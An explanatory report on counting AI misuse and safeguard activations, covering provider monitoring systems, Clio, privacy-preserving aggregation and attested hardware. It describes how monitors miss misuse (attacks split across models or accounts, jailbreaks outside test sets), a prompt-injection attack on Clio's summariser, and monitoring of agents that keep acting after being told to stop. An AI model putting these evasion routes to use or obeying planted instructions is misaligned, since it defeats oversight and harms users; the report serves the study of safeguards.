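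More than 2,000 companies have registered to report, but just over 300 sent reports in 2025, and five of those sent more than three quarters of the total. If a company that sends 30 percent of the reports starts detecting half as much abuse as before, the worldwide total falls by 15 percent. An industry count of AI safeguard activations would probably be just as concentrated, since a few providers handle much of the hosted traffic.

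#### The lapse of 2026

The EU's exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026, after the European Parliament voted in March against another extension. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, the BKA, had warned that tips would fall drastically, but this time they did not. In late June, Meister (2026) reported in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, that the BKA was still receiving more than 500 tips a day from the United States. The number had gone down slightly, but the BKA said that the number regularly fluctuates and that it had found no concrete connection with the end of the exemption.

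For comparison, Germany received 205,728 such tips in 2024, or about 562 a day, according to a joint release by the country's interior ministry, the BKA and the federal commissioner on child sexual abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025).

The companies' decisions probably explain most of why this gap in the law affected the count so differently from the similar gap in 2020. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap announced that they would keep scanning, and relied on other legal grounds, such as the EU's Digital Services Act or their own terms of service. Meta's decision mattered most, because its platforms were among the largest reporters in 2023 and 2024, and the center had not listed Facebook among the companies that committed to keep scanning in December 2020.

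The German figures show that tips kept coming for about twelve weeks without the exemption, but that is not enough to support Meister's conclusion that the exemption was unnecessary. The four companies were taking a legal risk, which lawyers called a "gray area" according to Tar (2026), in *Platforms face EU legal ‘gray zone’*. A court ruling against one of them could have ended its scanning at once. The figures also cover only one country, and smaller companies with less money for lawyers may have stopped scanning.

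The EU restored the exemption on 31 July 2026, and it runs until 3 April 2028. The new version excludes certain end-to-end encrypted communications, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. WhatsApp and Signal are among the services it doesn't cover, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). If more messages move to encrypted services before 2028, EU-related reports could keep falling even while the exemption is in force.

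#### How many reports are genuine

Only about half of the tips that reach the BKA are relevant under German criminal law (52 percent in 2024). Meister calls the rest false reports, though some may show material that is disturbing but legal in Germany, or lack details that police need. If the same proportion applied to AI demand records, 960 records would represent about 500 genuine attempts, and the minimum number of attempts calculated earlier would fall by nearly half.

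Reviewers can disagree widely about that proportion. A spokesperson for the Swiss federal police said that just under ten percent of the roughly 9,000 reports the police had received in a year were criminally relevant. The center then examined the images and videos in every report it had made available to Switzerland for 2020, and estimated that at least 63 percent of the image-based referrals contained graphic abuse material. The two percentages are based on different definitions and different sets of reports, so both could be correct. The center could challenge the Swiss figure only because it still had the files.

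### When a partial count is still useful

People who favour counting can reply that no safety indicator captures everything, and that a provider should not ignore the demands it can see because others are hidden. This is a good argument for a single provider managing its own safeguards. A refinery can judge whether its own valves are adequate without knowing how often valves open at other refineries. If a provider's demand rate doubles and its safeguards fail on the same share of demands as before, twice as many harmful requests get through on its service, whatever happens on private computers.

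The provider has to keep its coverage stable or measure how it changes. It can check by running the same set of harmful test prompts through the safeguards every month. If the safeguards catch 70 percent of the prompts in March and 84 percent in April, that change alone could explain a rise of about a fifth in the count. But users invent jailbreaks that are not in the test set, so coverage of real attempts can fall while the test result stays at 84 percent.

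Test prompts also cannot detect users who leave. This hardly matters for the provider's own safety record, since a person who has gone to another service no longer threatens its safeguards. But a regulator could make a serious mistake by reading the lower count as evidence that fewer people in the country are trying to write ransomware, when some may have only changed services.

An analyst can follow the same deployments across a group of providers from one period to the next, much as retailers compare sales only at shops that were open in both years. Suppose eight providers record 4,000 demands in one quarter and 3,800 in the next, when two new companies join and record another 900. The published total rises by 17.5 percent to 4,700, but the count for the original eight falls by 5 percent. The count for the original eight better reflects any change in demand at those providers, because newcomers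 cannot affect it.

The deployments in a fixed group can still change, because a provider may replace the model, change the classifier or grant zero data retention (ZDR) to its largest customers. The group also becomes less representative over time. People who start using AI in 2027 may choose products that didn't exist when the analyst drew up the list, and people who want to avoid safeguards have particular reason to switch to products outside it. If the analyst added new deployments once a year and calculated one quarter's figure for both the old group and the new one, the series would stay current and the comparison would show how much of any jump came from the additions.

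The case for a partial count is even stronger when only the most capable closed models can provide the dangerous help. If no open-weight model can carry out a certain kind of attack on a power grid, anyone who asks a local model for it will get a poor answer, and the attempts that matter most will all go through a few companies. Those companies could agree on one definition and compare their figures directly. The large gap from local use would then matter much less. The remaining gaps would be jailbreaks and ZDR traffic, and providers have some means of estimating what they miss in both.

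An attacker can divide the work between models. They might use a local model to write the phishing emails and ordinary malware, and a closed model for one difficult step. On its own, that step may look like a legitimate question from a security engineer and set off no classifier, so the industry count would miss an attack that depended on the closed model.

The advantage is also temporary, because open models have recently matched the hacking ability of closed ones after about half a year. Suppose an industry body starts counting requests in January for attacks that are beyond the ability of any open model. By autumn, some of those attacks will probably be possible with a model that anyone can download. If the body then removes them from its definition, the count will drop even though nobody has stopped trying. The count may drop even if the body keeps them, because some people can switch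 to running open models on their own computers.

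## Safety monitoring on records the customer holds

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began offering business customers a compromise between deleting prompts at once and letting the provider keep them. The customer stores the text, and the provider's software searches it for signs of misuse. If the software finds any, it sends a safety signal, a short notice that gives details such as the type and severity of the problem but not the text. OpenAI calls its system Private Safety Processing, and Anthropic calls its own Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

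Both systems can compare requests made days apart, so they can detect demands that are lost under zero data retention (ZDR). Whether an industry total could ever include those demands depends largely on who receives the signals. OpenAI receives a short version of each signal, while Anthropic sends the signals to the customer and has been less clear about what it receives itself.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

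A thief with a bank employee's login might ask an OpenAI model about a weakness in a company's software on Monday and about remote access tools on Thursday. Under the design OpenAI previewed in August, both conversations would stay on infrastructure the bank controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the text, encrypted with keys that the bank controls and OpenAI's staff do not have.

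OpenAI's automated systems then examine the conversations together. The company did not explain in its preview how the systems decide which requests are related. But Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, pointed out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that they must keep some lasting trace of Monday's request. In practice the software also needs to decrypt the text to examine it, so the bank has to let it use the keys.

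The patterns OpenAI wants to find include repeated probing of safeguards, coordination across accounts, and threats disguised as routine research. The system also monitors AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) for behaviour such as continuing after the user has told them to stop. A count of its alerts would therefore mix harmful requests by people with harmful actions by models, unless OpenAI reported the two separately.

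When the software identifies a risk, the bank gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff cannot read the conversations, even flagged ones. The bank investigates using its own records. If the bank thinks OpenAI has made a mistake, it can share the relevant text in an appeal.

OpenAI had promised to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. By late November, its developer documentation listed the requirements for using the system and cited an appendix of the white paper, so both had happened by then. Customers who want ZDR with Private Safety Processing have to set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements.

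The version that uses OpenAI's storage is called Private Retention with Private Safety Processing (formerly "Eyes Off"). It makes an exception for legally required human review, which suggests that someone could decrypt the text under a legal order. That is hard to reconcile with the August promise unless the customer would have to supply the key. The documentation on data controls does not identify the key holder.

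Under Private Retention, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review on some of its programming interfaces. A random sample of known size would be useful for counting. If OpenAI kept 1 percent of requests and a better classifier found 40 harmful ones in the sample that the old classifier had missed, the full traffic would contain about 4,000 such requests. A sample is much worse at catching an attack spread over several requests. If OpenAI chose each request independently at that rate, it would keep both questions in an attack split between Monday and Thursday only about once in 10,000 cases. Sampling whole accounts would avoid the problem, but OpenAI would have to store much more text about each account chosen.

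### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

In November, Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the system it had announced after customers objected to its 30-day rule. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) illustrates the need for it with an operation from Anthropic's September threat report. The attackers targeted roughly 50 organisations with an AI agent that delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

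If the bank uses this system, its prompts and Claude's answers go to its own account with a cloud storage service such as Amazon S3. The bank encrypts the data with its own keys, decides who may see it, and logs each access. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy once the text has reached the bank's storage.

Anthropic's software then analyses a rolling window of traffic, adding new conversations as the oldest drop out. It looks for serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's credentials. The announcement doesn't give the length of the window. The Stack reported that customers would store the data under their own retention policies. If one customer deleted its text after a week and another kept it for a month, the same slow attack might set off an alert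 only at the second. The 30-day requirement for Anthropic's strongest models may set a minimum that prevents this.

When the software finds a potential threat, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The bank's security team can fetch the case from its cloud storage or through an API and load it into the software it already uses to manage security alerts. The case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to look up the conversations itself to find out what happened.

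A customer can adopt customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys or fully automated review without adopting the others, so some may continue to let Anthropic's reviewers read flagged conversations. Anthropic could use those reviews to estimate how often its software raises false alarms, but the customers that allow them probably do the least sensitive work, so the estimate may not be accurate for a bank or a law firm.

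According to Anthropic's data retention documentation, a customer using this form of ZDR can't submit new batch jobs or run sessions on Anthropic's managed agent service. A bank that needs either has to do that work under other terms, so its requests end up in two sets of records.

On Amazon Bedrock and the Claude service that Google manages, the cloud company runs its own version of the safeguards, and all the data stays in its environment. Anthropic's September plan included Microsoft Foundry, but Foundry did not yet support the system in late November.

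#### What Anthropic learns when a case opens

Anthropic states that its staff do not read the text under fully automated review. Its announcement and retention documentation do not specify whether Anthropic receives a copy of the Safety Case, only its category, or nothing. According to the announcement, flags go directly to the customer, whose staff then handle them.

On the platforms that Anthropic runs, its own software does the monitoring, so the company could count cases as it opens them. If a Safety Case is one of the classifier results it keeps for ZDR customers, it already has the number. But Anthropic wrote its rule on those results for ZDR arrangements in general, and the rule may apply only to classifiers that check single requests.

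Read literally, Anthropic's two-year exception for flagged conversations could cover the conversations behind a Safety Case, which would conflict with the assurance that Anthropic keeps no copy. The company may mean the exception only for flags from the older classifiers, but it does not explain in its retention documentation how the two rules apply together.

On Bedrock and Google's managed version, Anthropic may not even learn that a case exists. Amazon or Google would have to tell it.

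### What each company could count

Both systems restore several abilities that ZDR removes, at least while the text remains in storage. The software can recognise rewordings of one prompt, and a provider could run a new classifier over the previous weeks' text. But the companies have described these systems as ways to detect misuse, and neither promised in its announcement to publish a total.

The table sets out who could produce one.

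| | OpenAI's system | Anthropic's system, where Anthropic runs it | Anthropic's system on Bedrock and Google's managed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | Customer's storage, or OpenAI's in encrypted form | Customer's cloud storage | Customer's cloud storage |
| Who runs the monitoring | OpenAI | Anthropic | Amazon or Google |
| What the customer gets | Full alert | Safety Case without prompts or responses | Safety Case without prompts or responses |
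| What the model's developer gets | Category and severity | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who could add up the alerts | OpenAI | Anthropic, if it keeps a tally | Amazon or Google, if they keep a tally |

OpenAI can count alerts more easily because it receives one signal for each, and it can sort the signals by category and severity without seeing a prompt. A total for Claude would need figures from at least three companies, and those companies would have to open cases by the same rules. Customers could also report their own numbers, but an analyst would have to collect them from hundreds of banks and hospitals, many of which would rather not disclose how often somebody tried to misuse their systems.

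The totals would also be in different units. Under ZDR, 300 rewordings of a ransomware prompt could produce 300 blocks, while the new monitoring might group them into one case. A provider that added its cases to its blocks would count the same episode 301 times, so it should publish the two figures separately.

#### Categories and cases

OpenAI's preview did not list the categories that its signals use, so nobody can tell from it whether they match Anthropic's. OpenAI has another set of alerts, which it does not present as part of Private Safety Processing, and their categories differ from Anthropic's. These alerts come from a system, described in OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, that checks whether an agent has understood its instructions. OpenAI's *Safety* lists their categories as potentially unintended data transfers, data access and destructive activity, plus "other". If an agent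 broke into a database, this system might report unintended data access, while Anthropic could file the same event under offensive cyber activity.

Anthropic and OpenAI use the word "case" differently. Anthropic opens a Safety Case when its software detects a potential threat. In OpenAI's API, a safety case carries a warning or deactivation notice to a particular user or other entity. Suppose each company's software flags 100 incidents and 80 turn out to be harmless. Anthropic's system would have opened 100 cases, while OpenAI's might show only 20 if the company warned or cut off only the users behind the other 20 incidents.

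Coverage can also vary within one company. OpenAI's misalignment monitoring covers requests made through its newer Responses interface but not through the older Chat Completions interface. If a customer moves an agent from the older interface to the newer one, its alerts may rise from zero even though its behavior hasn't changed.

#### One campaign, several customers

Both companies want to catch misuse that spans several accounts. But a single customer, such as a large bank, may have thousands of accounts, so a system could catch this misuse without comparing one customer with another. Neither company said in its announcement that it would compare customers. Doing so would be difficult because each customer's text is stored separately under separate keys.

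Suppose a gang has stolen logins from several companies and sends twelve suspicious requests, and the software opens a case whenever it finds five related ones at the same customer. The same twelve requests add one case to the count if the gang sends them all through one company's login, two if it sends six through each of two companies, and none if it sends four through each of three.

A provider that receives signals could try to match them afterwards, but it would need more than a category and a severity. Three "cyber, high severity" alerts on one afternoon might well be connected, but OpenAI would have to ask the customers for more information to tell whether they came from one gang or from three unrelated security teams running tests.

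#### Who has to report the number

The main AI laws don't require anyone to report a safeguard activation. After a serious incident, the EU's Code of Practice calls for a company to report only the near misses it knows about. If Safety Cases go to customers and Anthropic keeps no record of them, Anthropic may have fewer near misses to report than if it stored the cases itself for 30 days, even though its software detects just as many.

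If a bank learns from a case that its credentials have been stolen, it may have to notify its regulator. That notice would concern the breach and would not normally appear in a count of AI safeguard activations.

### Access, investigation and checking

Critics have questioned whether the data is out of the provider's reach. MindStudio, a software company, argues that Anthropic keeps standing permission to read what its customers store, so "zero data custody" would be a more accurate name than "zero data retention". The criticism of the name is fair, because text that used to disappear now exists for weeks and Anthropic's software can go back to it. A court could also order the bank to produce the text.

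Access by software is still much narrower than access by staff. Even under ZDR, the bank briefly trusts the provider's computers with each prompt, and with monitoring it must also trust them with older text. One customer quoted in Anthropic's announcement wanted this arrangement, in which the customer keeps the records and Anthropic runs the detection. It solves most of the problem for a law firm that mainly worries about a stranger reading a client's file. A customer that must not keep such text at all is better off with ordinary ZDR, if the provider still offers it.

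Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* also warned heads of security at regulated firms that they would now have to staff the alert queue. Gogia said similarly of OpenAI's system that ZDR moves the burden of investigation without removing it. Anthropic does not charge for the safeguards, but customers who store their own data pay for the storage and for each time software reads the data.

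Many large customers asked for this work. Anthropic reports that regulated firms wanted their own people to review flags because those people are already cleared to see privileged legal material or drug safety reports. They also know things Anthropic does not, such as whether their bank hired a security firm to attack its systems that week. A small company with no security team lacks these advantages, and its cases may go unread. The problem is worse if the person misusing the model also receives the alerts. OpenAI can then act on its own copy of the signal, but Anthropic would need some signal of its own.

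The main problem for counting is that the result of each investigation stays with the customer. Suppose OpenAI receives 1,000 signals in a quarter and restricts accounts over 100 of them. Customers have a reason to appeal mistaken restrictions, so OpenAI will learn about some of those false alarms. It will hear little about the other 900, because a customer who has lost nothing has no need to report that an alert was harmless. Both companies could fix much of this by asking customers to mark each alert as real, false or unclear and to return only that mark.

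The hardest objection to answer is that outsiders cannot check the signals. Gogia considers the design entirely workable, since security companies have relied on this kind of indirect evidence for a generation, but expects verification to be difficult. Customers who kept their own records can look up an alert in them. OpenAI's misalignment alerts include a request number for this purpose, but the stated reason is blank for ZDR requests, and a fuller explanation is available only for some of them and only for a limited time. OpenAI also warns that these alerts are not a complete audit history. A regulator with neither the text nor the alerts would have to trust the provider's total.

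In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, proposes a partial answer. Confidential computing processes data in a protected part of a chip that the server's operator cannot read. Remote attestation lets that chip prove to someone elsewhere which software it is running. Tetali argues that, together, such methods can give stronger and more auditable guarantees than a company's written policy, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates matter for a count because proof that a server ran an approved program in June is weak evidence of what it ran in July if the provider has since replaced the program.

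These methods are good at proving who could read the text, but they don't show that the program classified it correctly or that the provider included every alert in its total. A customer could test the program's accuracy by sending a planned series of suspicious requests, with the provider's agreement, and checking whether an alert arrives. If several banks ran the same series at both companies, they could roughly compare what each system detects without showing anyone a real conversation.

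Neither system covers everyone who uses a hosted model. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had ZDR. Neither system covers models that people run on their own computers. A company that runs an open-weight model could store its prompts and search them with similar software, but no signal would go to OpenAI or Anthropic.

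## Counting safeguard activations without keeping prompts

The simplest way to count safeguard activations without keeping prompts is to record only a daily total, which a provider can already do under zero data retention (ZDR). When the classifier blocks a ransomware request, the provider's software adds one to that day's cyber misuse total and deletes the text.

A provider that counts safeguard activations without keeping the prompts cannot later group rewordings of one prompt, remove false alarms or check what a better classifier would have found. It can fix some of these problems, but only by deciding what to count before the requests arrive.

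Because users may reword a blocked prompt and try again, the software can count accounts as well as requests. To do this, it needs to keep a list of the accounts it has already counted that day, which it can erase at midnight. If the table then shows 300 blocked requests from one account, an analyst can guess that they belong to one episode. To check for false alarms, a second, slower classifier can score each blocked prompt before the software deletes it, and the table can record how often the two classifiers disagree. This is a weaker check than having a person read the text, because both classifiers may make the same mistake.

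The provider can also prepare for a change of threshold by counting requests by score band, including requests it did not block. If it later lowers the threshold, an analyst can add the newly covered bands to the earlier months' counts and make a fair comparison.

Every extra column also divides the total into smaller cells. Ten categories, ten score bands, five models and 30 days make 15,000 cells a month. Many of them would count only one or two activations, few enough to identify someone.

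### Clio and its successors

In 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, a system that uses AI models to summarise large numbers of conversations so that staff can see how people use Claude without reading what they wrote. Clio still needs the conversations to be stored.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which a small model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user asked for, leaving out names and other private details. A second model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. K-means, a standard algorithm, then groups answers with similar embeddings. A larger model reads a sample from each group, writes a title and a two-sentence description, and arranges the groups into a hierarchy. An analyst could start at software development and work down to a group about code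 that encrypts files. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio has four layers of privacy protection. It instructs its models to omit private information when they summarise a conversation and again when they describe a group of conversations. It also drops any group with too few accounts or conversations, and uses another model to remove descriptions that could identify someone. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10 percent of the originals contained information that could identify a person or a specific group, compared with about 1.5 percent of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. An automated auditor made these judgements, and it was right 98 percent of the time on a separate set of prepared examples.

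Clio is less accurate on harmful conversations, which matter most for a demand count. It sorted about 19,500 artificial chats with known topics into 20 broad categories and got 94 percent right. On a similar set about harmful topics, it got 84 percent right. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy partly to Claude's reluctance to write realistic harmful chats for the test. If Clio miscategorizes about one harmful conversation in six, totals by type of harm could be far off, although some of the errors would cancel out.

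Anthropic has also used Clio to look for gaps in its classifiers. A model rated how concerning each conversation in a sample was, and the team compared the ratings with the classifiers' flags for each group of conversations. The classifiers wrongly flagged job applications, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. In a group of role-play conversations with sensitive themes, they flagged only 31 percent. This kind of comparison helps a provider estimate its coverage for each kind of misuse, if the model's ratings are reliable.

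The minimum group size protects the privacy of people such as a patient with an unusual illness, but it also makes Clio a poor tool for rare events. Suppose 12 people each ask once for help with a biological weapon in a month when the provider handles ten million conversations. If a group needs at least 50 accounts, these 12 requests disappear from the results. Sampling makes the problem worse. A random sample of 250,000 conversations would contain 0.3 of these requests on average and would have about a 74 percent chance of containing none.

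For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore runs a version without the minimum sizes or the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace its results to individual accounts. Even this version finds only patterns that many conversations share, and it excludes trusted organisations with ZDR. Anthropic doesn't publish how many groups Clio creates, because attackers could use the number to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

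Clio is now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which two university labs and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. They chose their own questions but saw only categories and percentages. Because nobody could read the text, mistakes caused by a badly worded question were hard to catch. Anthropic also altered or removed categories that described how users had got around its safeguards. That is a reasonable precaution, but a demand count also misses successful evasions.

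Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against using these groups to measure how common a harm is. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, and a model that has to name a problem in every conversation will name one even when nothing went wrong. To measure how common a harm is, the company recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories and counting them, which is much closer to the simple counter.

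Researchers dispute how well the system protects privacy. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results, and the team could not. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue in *CLIOPATRA* that the audit did not rule out their attack, in which an outsider plants conversations. The attacker knows a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and writes chats that resemble the patient's. If the minimum group size is 50, the attacker plants 49 copies, so the system keeps the group only if the patient's chat joins it. Hidden instructions in the copies then tell the summarising model to include the patient's disease in the description. In tests on a local copy of Clio with artificial medical chats, the attack recovered the disease in up to 65 percent of cases and was almost never wrong when it produced an answer.

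Anthropic considers the attack possible but thinks it would take far more effort than the reward justifies. It publishes the sampling period only after a study, so an attacker would not know when to plant the chats, and random sampling would leave most of them out. Annamalai and colleagues reply that privacy then depends on how hard it is to insert huge numbers of conversations, and that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's details in advance. The dispute matters less for a demand count, because the attack needs a free-text description to reveal the secret, and a table with fixed headings doesn't include one.

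### Adding up numbers that nobody reveals

Clio works inside one company that already holds the conversations. An industry total needs figures from many organisations, some of which would rather not reveal how often their staff, or intruders, set off a safeguard. With secure aggregation, each organisation splits its figure into random-looking shares and sends them to different servers. No single server can read an organisation's figure, but together the servers can compute the sum.

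Suppose a bank had 3 blocked requests about biological weapons, a hospital had 7 and a law firm had 2. Each picks a random number from 0 to 999 and sends it to server A, then sends server B the number that makes the two numbers add up to its true count, ignoring any thousands.

| | True count | Share for server A | Share for server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 3 | 418 | 585 |
| Hospital | 7 | 902 | 105 |
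| Law firm | 2 | 256 | 746 |
| Sum without thousands | 12 | 576 | 436 |

The bank's shares, 418 and 585, add up to 1,003, which becomes 3 when the thousand is dropped. Whoever runs server A can't learn anything from the 418, because the bank was equally likely to pick any other number. Each server adds up the shares it received and publishes only the sum. The two sums, 576 and 436, add up to 1,012, and dropping the thousand gives the correct total, 12. Different organisations have to run the two servers, because anyone who saw both columns could work out every row.

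A careless or dishonest contributor could ruin the total by sending shares that add up to 900. Prio, a system that Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh published in 2017, lets the servers check that a hidden number is within an allowed range. Apple and Google used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to collect statistics from exposure notification apps. Its successor, Prio3, appears in the Internet Research Task Force's draft *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (2026). According to the draft, no server sees an individual value as long as at least one server follows the rules. A companion specification, *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (2026) by Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, covers the messages between the parties and was still a draft in October 2026.

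The range check cannot show that a figure is true. If the bank had 30 blocked requests and enters 3, the servers will accept the false figure. Contributors can also work together to uncover another's figure. If the hospital and the law firm share their figures, they can subtract both from the total of 12 and learn the bank's. This is a realistic concern for an AI industry total, which might have only five or six large contributors.

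Hiding the individual figures also prevents analysts from excluding reports that distort the total. Amazon's reports from its scans of training data made up most of the AI-related child abuse reports in 2025, and analysts could set them aside only because they knew who had sent them. With secure aggregation, they would have seen only the inflated total.

### Hiding one contributor in random noise

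An exact total can reveal what someone did even if the underlying records stay private. Suppose a provider publishes a category only if at least 50 accounts fall into it. An attacker opens 49 accounts and sends one biological-weapons request from each. If the category appears in the table, the attacker learns that at least one other person has made such a request.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each total before anyone publishes it. The definition compares two sets of data, D and D′, that are the same except that one of them lacks one account. A publishing method M satisfies the definition if, for every set of possible results S and whichever of the two sets has the extra account,

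Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. With ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so no result can be more than 1.65 times as likely with a given account in the data as without it. If an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a particular nurse's account is in the data, the published figure can raise that to at most 62 percent.

Counts are usually protected by adding noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. Its scale is the most that one account can change the count, divided by ε, and its standard deviation is √2 times the scale. With ε = 0.5, if each account can add at most one event, the scale is 2 and the standard deviation is about 2.8. If an account can add up to 50 events, the scale is 100 and the standard deviation is about 141. The table shows the effect on a true count of 12.

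| | At most 1 event per account | At most 50 events per account |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise | 2.8 | 141 |
| Range that contains 95% of published figures | 6 to 18 | −288 to 312 |
| Chance of a published figure below zero | 0.1% | 44% |

With the lower limit, a reader can tell that the category had roughly a dozen requests and would probably notice if the number doubled. With the higher limit, a reader can learn almost nothing from the published figure. The same noise would hardly matter for a large category, since an error of 300 in 41,000 cyber requests is less than 1 percent. As with minimum group sizes, the counts of rare and severe requests lose the most information.

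The lower limit also undercounts repeated requests from the same user. Twelve biological-weapons requests from 12 accounts would all enter the total, but 12 from one persistent user would be cut to 1 before the software adds any noise. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that can set such limits automatically, at about the 83rd percentile of what people contribute. That is sensible for learning which features are popular, but a person who tries hundreds of jailbreaks would be far above that percentile, so the system would discard most of their attempts.

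Regular publication weakens the protection because an outsider can combine the figures. If the same account can appear in twelve monthly tables, each with ε = 0.5, the guarantee for the whole year weakens to ε = 6. In the worst case, the year's figures could then shift an outsider's odds that a given account is in the data by a factor of about 400. To keep the yearly ε at 0.5, the provider would have to add twelve times as much noise to each month, and the true count of 12 would again be too small to distinguish from the noise.

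The amount of noise in the total also depends on who adds it. If 1,000 customers each add noise with a standard deviation of 2.8 before they report, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of about 89, compared with 2.8 if a trusted party adds noise once, after computing the sum.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies differential privacy to summaries of the kind Clio produces. The system adds protection when it forms groups, chooses keywords to describe them and counts their members. Its guarantee does not depend on predicting what an attacker will try. Annamalai and colleagues see that dependence as Clio's main weakness. But no system with a formal guarantee of this kind can accurately describe a group of one or two people, because the guarantee is meant to hide them.

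### Hardware that shows which program did the counting

If noise is added only once, to the total, some party must see the exact total, and the public has to trust that party to release only the noisy version. Attested hardware, which combines confidential computing with remote attestation, can replace much of this trust. The chip that runs the counting program computes a hash of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters it, and signs the hash with a protected key. An outsider can build the program from its published source code, compute its hash and compare it with the signed one. If the hashes match and the published program releases only noisy totals, nothing else should leave the machine.

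Google's system combines this hardware with differential privacy and was in production in 2025. A phone encrypts its data and attaches a policy that lists the programs allowed to process it. A key service, which also runs on attested hardware, gives the decryption key only to those programs. One of them can be a small language model that sorts text into topics. In Google's Recorder app, the system estimated how common different topics were in users' transcripts without letting staff read any. The system also limits how often one upload can enter a published result, so the operator cannot rerun the same query until the added noise averages out.

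A provider could build a demand count in much the same way, by replacing the topic model with a misuse classifier. Outsiders could then confirm that the prompts went only to that classifier and that the total came from the published program.

Cheu and colleagues list several limits. The operator may still learn something from side channels, such as the length of the encrypted text or the time the program takes to process it. The operator could also feed in fake data, although the noise limits what it can learn about a real person that way. Outsiders cannot verify that the system deletes old uploads on time, and the design assumes that the chip maker is independent of the operator. Fake data would harm a safety indicator more than it would harm privacy, because enough of it could raise the total to any level.

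Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used attested hardware in Amazon's cloud to run a safeguard that checks an AI agent's inputs and outputs. A user who receives an answer can verify that the check took place. Verification correctly failed every time they changed the safeguard's code, the answer or the signed statement. The setup made responses about 34 percent slower on average. The server cost about 19 cents an hour, more than 18 times the price of a basic one.

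Proof that a safeguard ran doesn't show that its decision was correct. In their test on a public set of chats, the classifier Llama Guard 3 caught 54 percent of the unsafe content, and 59 percent of its flags were correct. For every 100 unsafe items, it would therefore raise about 92 flags, 54 of them correct and 38 false. The total is close to 100 only because the false flags offset most of the 46 misses. A developer can also study the published safeguard and design an agent that gets past it. Users still have to trust the cloud company that signs the statement.

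This design can't guarantee a complete count because each proof covers only one answer. Even if every proof is valid, the developer could have produced other answers on a server without the safeguard. Users could prevent this if their software refused to send prompts to any machine that fails the check, as Apple's devices do with its private AI service.

### Recognising misuse from fingerprints and chip activity

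The methods so far either read each prompt once or combine figures from software that has. Two research projects try to recognise misuse without using readable text, which could help with duplicates and with services whose operators cannot see the prompts.

*BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) addresses a problem at Microsoft, where all three work. Privacy rules prevent the company's separate AI services from sharing suspicious prompts with each other, so one service may block an attack that another has missed for months. The system removes names and other personal details from a flagged prompt, converts the rest into an embedding, replaces each number in the embedding with a bit that records whether the number is positive, and flips some of the bits at random. The service sends the resulting fingerprint to the others, which search their own logs for similar fingerprints and report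 only how many they found.

BinaryShield matched reworded attacks with an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.77 for an older fingerprinting method. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false matches. When attacks were hidden among many ordinary chats, BinaryShield found the right match 79 percent of the time. A provider could use such fingerprints to recognise that 300 blocked requests are versions of one prompt, but could not tell from them whether one person sent all 300 or 300 people copied a jailbreak from the same forum.

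Randomly flipping bits in the fingerprints protects prompts less than it may appear to. At the setting used in the main tests, the system flips about 92 of 768 bits, while two unrelated random fingerprints differ in about 384. Someone who obtains a fingerprint can therefore test a guess at the prompt by fingerprinting the guess and checking whether the two are close, which is also how the system's matching works. The text stays hidden from people who have no idea what it was, but a manager who suspects an employee of making a particular request might be able to confirm it.

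*RouteScan* (2026) detects harmful requests from the activity of the graphics processor, without using the prompt. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which contain many small networks and send each piece of text through only a few of them. The choice of networks leaves a pattern in the processor's activity, and RouteScan uses that pattern to classify the request while the model is still processing the prompt. On open-weight models it scored above 0.91 on AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. The tests included jailbreaks that the detector had not seen.

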